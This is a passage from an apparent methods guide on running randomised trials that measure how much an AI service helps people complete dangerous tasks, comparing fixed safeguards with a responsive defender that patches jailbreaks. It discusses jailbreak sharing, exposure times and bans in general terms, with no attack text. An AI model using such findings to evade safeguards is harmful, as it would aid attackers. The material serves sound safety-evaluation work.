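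For groups of 20 with r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Ten such groups contain 200 people but provide about as much information as 69 independent people. If the groups are split evenly between two arms, each arm has five groups, equivalent to about 34 independent people.

| Groups | People in each | Total people | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 69 |
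| 10 | 40 | 400 | 82 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 |

Doubling the size of each of the ten groups adds only 13 people's worth of information, and no increase in group size could raise the total above 100. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives an example with 15 groups per arm and r = 0.05. A trial like that has at most about a 62% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 50%, however large the groups are. Smaller groups provide more information per person, but a forum of five people may find and share too few jailbreaks to resemble a real forum.

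Five groups per arm is very few. A randomisation test compares the trial's result with those from every other way of assigning the groups, and it needs at least four groups per arm to produce a p-value below 0.05 (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*). With five per arm there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which the trial could not meet even if every group with a responsive defender did worse than every group with fixed safeguards. Meeting it would require at least six groups per arm.

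That minimum is still far too small to detect modest effects. A four-arm trial about twice the size of the Boston one could have eight groups of ten in each arm. If r is 0.1, each arm would give about as much information as 42 independent people. If success fell from 16% with fixed safeguards to 11% with a responsive defender, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 16 points either side of the estimate. Researchers would need nearly 1,400 people in each of those two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 0.05 threshold. A trial that companies could afford will therefore detect only large differences in final success.

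The value of r is also uncertain. It could be much higher with fixed safeguards than without AI, because one unpatched jailbreak could help a whole group for weeks. If r were 0.3, eight groups of ten would give about as much information as 22 independent participants. A pilot could give a rough estimate of r, and researchers should check how the required sample size changes if that estimate is wrong.

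Standard methods also produce too many false positives when there are few groups. Hemming and Taljaard recommend a correction for trials with fewer than about 40 groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that 64 of 99 published trials were at risk of excess false positives. Fifty had fewer than 40 groups and reported no suitable correction, while the other 14 reported no method that accounted for groups. A simple alternative is to calculate one success rate for each group and compare those rates.

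### Parallel groups or staggered switches

In a parallel design, each group keeps the same kind of defender throughout the trial. In a stepped-wedge design, every group starts with fixed safeguards and switches to the responsive defender on a randomly chosen date. Researchers can then compare each group with itself before and after the switch, as well as with other groups, which can give more precise results from the same number of groups.

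The main difficulty is that groups face the responsive defender mostly in the later weeks, when other things may have changed too. In the table, four sets of groups switch from fixed safeguards (F) to a responsive defender (R), two weeks apart, and new people attempt a short task every two weeks. The defender always lowers the success rate by 5 points, and a new model released at the start of week 7 raises it by 10 points for everyone.

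| Groups | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F 16% | R 11% | R 11% | R 21% | R 21% |
| B | F 16% | F 16% | R 11% | R 21% | R 21% |
| C | F 16% | F 16% | F 16% | R 21% | R 21% |
| D | F 16% | F 16% | F 16% | F 26% | R 21% |

The average success rate is 17% with fixed safeguards and 18% with a responsive defender, so comparing the averages suggests that the defender helped attackers. Comparing groups within the same two weeks gives the correct 5-point reduction. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls these comparisons "vertical" and notes that they preserve the benefit of random assignment. The medical reporting standard described in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* requires authors to report whether and how they adjusted for time.

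In a parallel trial over the same ten weeks, the averages would be 20% with fixed safeguards and 15% with a responsive defender, which again gives the correct difference. But if only the responsive arm got the new model, the averages would be 16% and 15%, and the defender would seem almost useless. Any update should therefore reach both arms on the same day. Researchers also need clear version labels because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, providers can change a model without telling anyone.

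A new model release can also change how much the defender reduces success. If the defender reduced success by 5 points with the old model and 10 with the new one, a parallel trial would give an average between the two, which would be wrong for both models. Researchers should then report the periods before and after the release separately, even though each estimate will be less precise.

Stepped-wedge trials have another problem if the defender improves with practice. A common analysis assumes that the full effect arrives at once and then stays constant. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that if the effect changes after the switch, this analysis gives a weighted sum of the effects in each period, and some of the weights can be negative. The table applies their formula to the four switching dates, using groups of about ten, r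 of about 0.1 and invented reductions.

| Period since the switch | True reduction in success | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 points | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second | 2 points | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Third | 6 points | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| Fourth | 12 points | −0.15 | −1.8 |

The defender actually reduces success by an average of 5 points, but the estimated reduction is −1.5 points, so the defender appears to raise success. Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating the effect separately for each period since the switch and then averaging the estimates.

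That solution works if the effect depends only on how long a group has had the defender. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) found that this kind of analysis can also give an answer with the wrong sign if the effect depends on the calendar date instead. The paper did not study effects that depend on both, which an AI trial could easily have, because patches accumulate after the switch and new models come out on particular dates. Once every group has switched, there is also no group without the defender to compare against, so a stepped-wedge trial can't show how a model released in the last two weeks changed the defender's effect.

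Participants can also carry over what they gained in one period to the next. Someone who saved a detailed plan under fixed safeguards still has it after the switch. Recruiting new people for each period avoids this, but then nobody works on the task long enough to represent a patient attacker.

For these reasons, parallel groups are the better choice for a first trial. A stepped-wedge design is better when a company is introducing a new defence anyway and can't do so everywhere at once. *Five questions* calls the design a valid option in that case, but says there is no ethical justification for delaying a measure just to study it when researchers already have little doubt that it works.

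### Choosing outcomes

The natural main outcome for measuring uplift is whether a person completes the task by the end of the trial. Other outcomes can show how the defender made a difference, and some may reveal an effect that counting successes would miss.

Time to success shows whether the defender delayed people it didn't stop, but researchers shouldn't average it over successful participants alone. Suppose that with fixed safeguards, 8 of 100 people succeed on day 20 and another 8 on day 50, an average of 35 days. If a responsive defender stops five of those who would have succeeded on day 50, the average falls to 28 days, which would make it look as if the defender had sped attackers up. If researchers instead include all 100 people, and count 56 days for anyone who hasn't succeeded by the end of week 8, the average is 52.6 days with fixed safeguards and 52.9 days with the responsive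 defender, which correctly shows a small delay.

Researchers also have to keep following participants after a ban. If they stop, standard methods for analysing waiting times assume that banned participants would have done as well as the rest. In the example with 40 bans, this assumption would again give 17% instead of 12% if all the bans came on the first day.

A useful access day is a day on which a participant gets at least one helpful answer that the safeguards should have blocked. Counting these days gives more information per person than recording a single success or failure, so a trial may detect a fall from 20 useful days to 12 even if it can't detect a change in the success rate. The count is less closely tied to harm than success is, though, because one saved plan might help a participant more than ten days of minor answers.

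Exposure time is measured for each jailbreak rather than each person. A trial can measure it better than a company can, because researchers can read all the conversations afterwards and find jailbreaks that the defender never noticed. If a jailbreak first used on day 30 still works when the trial ends on day 56, its exposure time is at least 26 days, and leaving it out would make the defender look faster than it was.

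Finally, researchers need to count the harmless users whom the defender blocks or bans, which takes a large sample. If the defender bans none of 400 harmless users, the true rate of wrongful bans could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75,000 accounts on a service with 10 million.

### Drawing uplift as a curve

Researchers can calculate uplift on any day of the trial from the share of people in each arm who have succeeded so far, and plot the results over time as a curve. The figures below are invented.

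| Day | No AI | Fixed safeguards | Responsive defender | Uplift, fixed | Uplift, responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 28 | 3% | 8% | 6% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 42 | 5% | 12% | 9% | 7 points | 4 points |
| 56 | 8% | 16% | 11% | 8 points | 3 points |

In this example, a two-week trial would find no difference between the two kinds of safeguards. Uplift with the responsive defender also falls after day 42, because people without AI are catching up, not because any successes are reversed. Part of the AI's effect was to help people finish sooner, which can still matter because it gives others less time to discover an attack.

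The graph should show the uncertainty at each point and mark the dates of patches and model releases. A second graph of useful access days per week would show more directly whether access falls after a patch and how quickly attackers regain it.

Kenny and colleagues suggest summarising such a curve by its average or its long-term level. Averaged over the four dates in the table, uplift is 5.5 points with fixed safeguards and 3 with a responsive defender. These averages depend on the length of the trial, so researchers shouldn't compare an average over two weeks with one over eight.

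### What to report

The report of a trial needs enough detail for readers to work out what each participant faced. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, has provisional advice for uplift studies. It notes that safeguards can lower participants' performance through refusals or harmless but unhelpful answers. If the defender responds during the trial, the report also has to show how those safeguards changed.

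| Item | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Dates | Start and end of the trial, model releases, and any dates on which groups switched |
| Versions | The model, classifier and blocking threshold that each group had on each day |
| Response policy | The version registered before the trial, and every missed deadline or other departure from it |
| Groups | Number and size in each arm, the estimated r, and how the analysis accounted for it |
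| Participants | How many people the researchers assigned, followed to the end and included in the analysis, by arm |
| Patches | When someone first used each jailbreak, when the defender found and patched it, and whether a variant worked later |
| Bans | The date and trigger of each ban, and how many bans reviewers reversed |
| Returns | How many banned participants came back, how long it took and what it cost them |
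| Harmless use | The share of harmless requests blocked and harmless accounts banned |
| Results | Every planned outcome with its interval, including those that showed no effect |

Researchers can publish the dates and counts but show the jailbreaks and exact thresholds only to vetted reviewers. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest this approach for sensitive studies.

*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a template for stating the main result. For a trial with eight groups of ten per arm, the completed statement might read: "Among novices attempting this task, assignment to the service with a responsive defender raised success within 56 days by 3 percentage points (95% interval −11 to 17), compared with internet access alone." Applying the result to experts or to next year's model would require further evidence.

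### Signs of a misleading analysis

The first check is whether the number of people analysed matches the number assigned. If a trial assigns 100 people to an arm but reports results for only 60, the other 40 may be the ones the defender banned.

Readers can also check whether the analysis accounted for groups. In the earlier example with eight groups of ten per arm, treating the 80 people in each arm as independent would give an interval of about ±11 points instead of ±16. If the published interval matches the narrower one, the analysis probably didn't account for the groups.

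Readers should also be suspicious of a headline result from an unexpected date. In the uplift table, someone could report the 3 points on day 56 to make the responsive defender look effective, or the 4 points on day 42 to make the AI look dangerous. Researchers should therefore set the date of the headline result in the registered plan.

The most serious mistake would be to treat a failure to detect uplift as proof that the service is safe. Careless participants and missing data tend to hide a difference between groups. This works against the company in most drug trials, where it hopes to find a difference, but it can favour a company testing for dangerous uplift, which usually hopes to find none. ICH warns that groups can look more alike after people stop their assigned treatment, even if the treatments differ. In an uplift trial, this could happen if participants in both arms gave up because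 the pay was poor.

To support a claim of safety, researchers should set a limit on acceptable uplift in advance, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. If the limit were 5 points, the result of 3 points would not support the claim, because its interval runs from −11 to 17.
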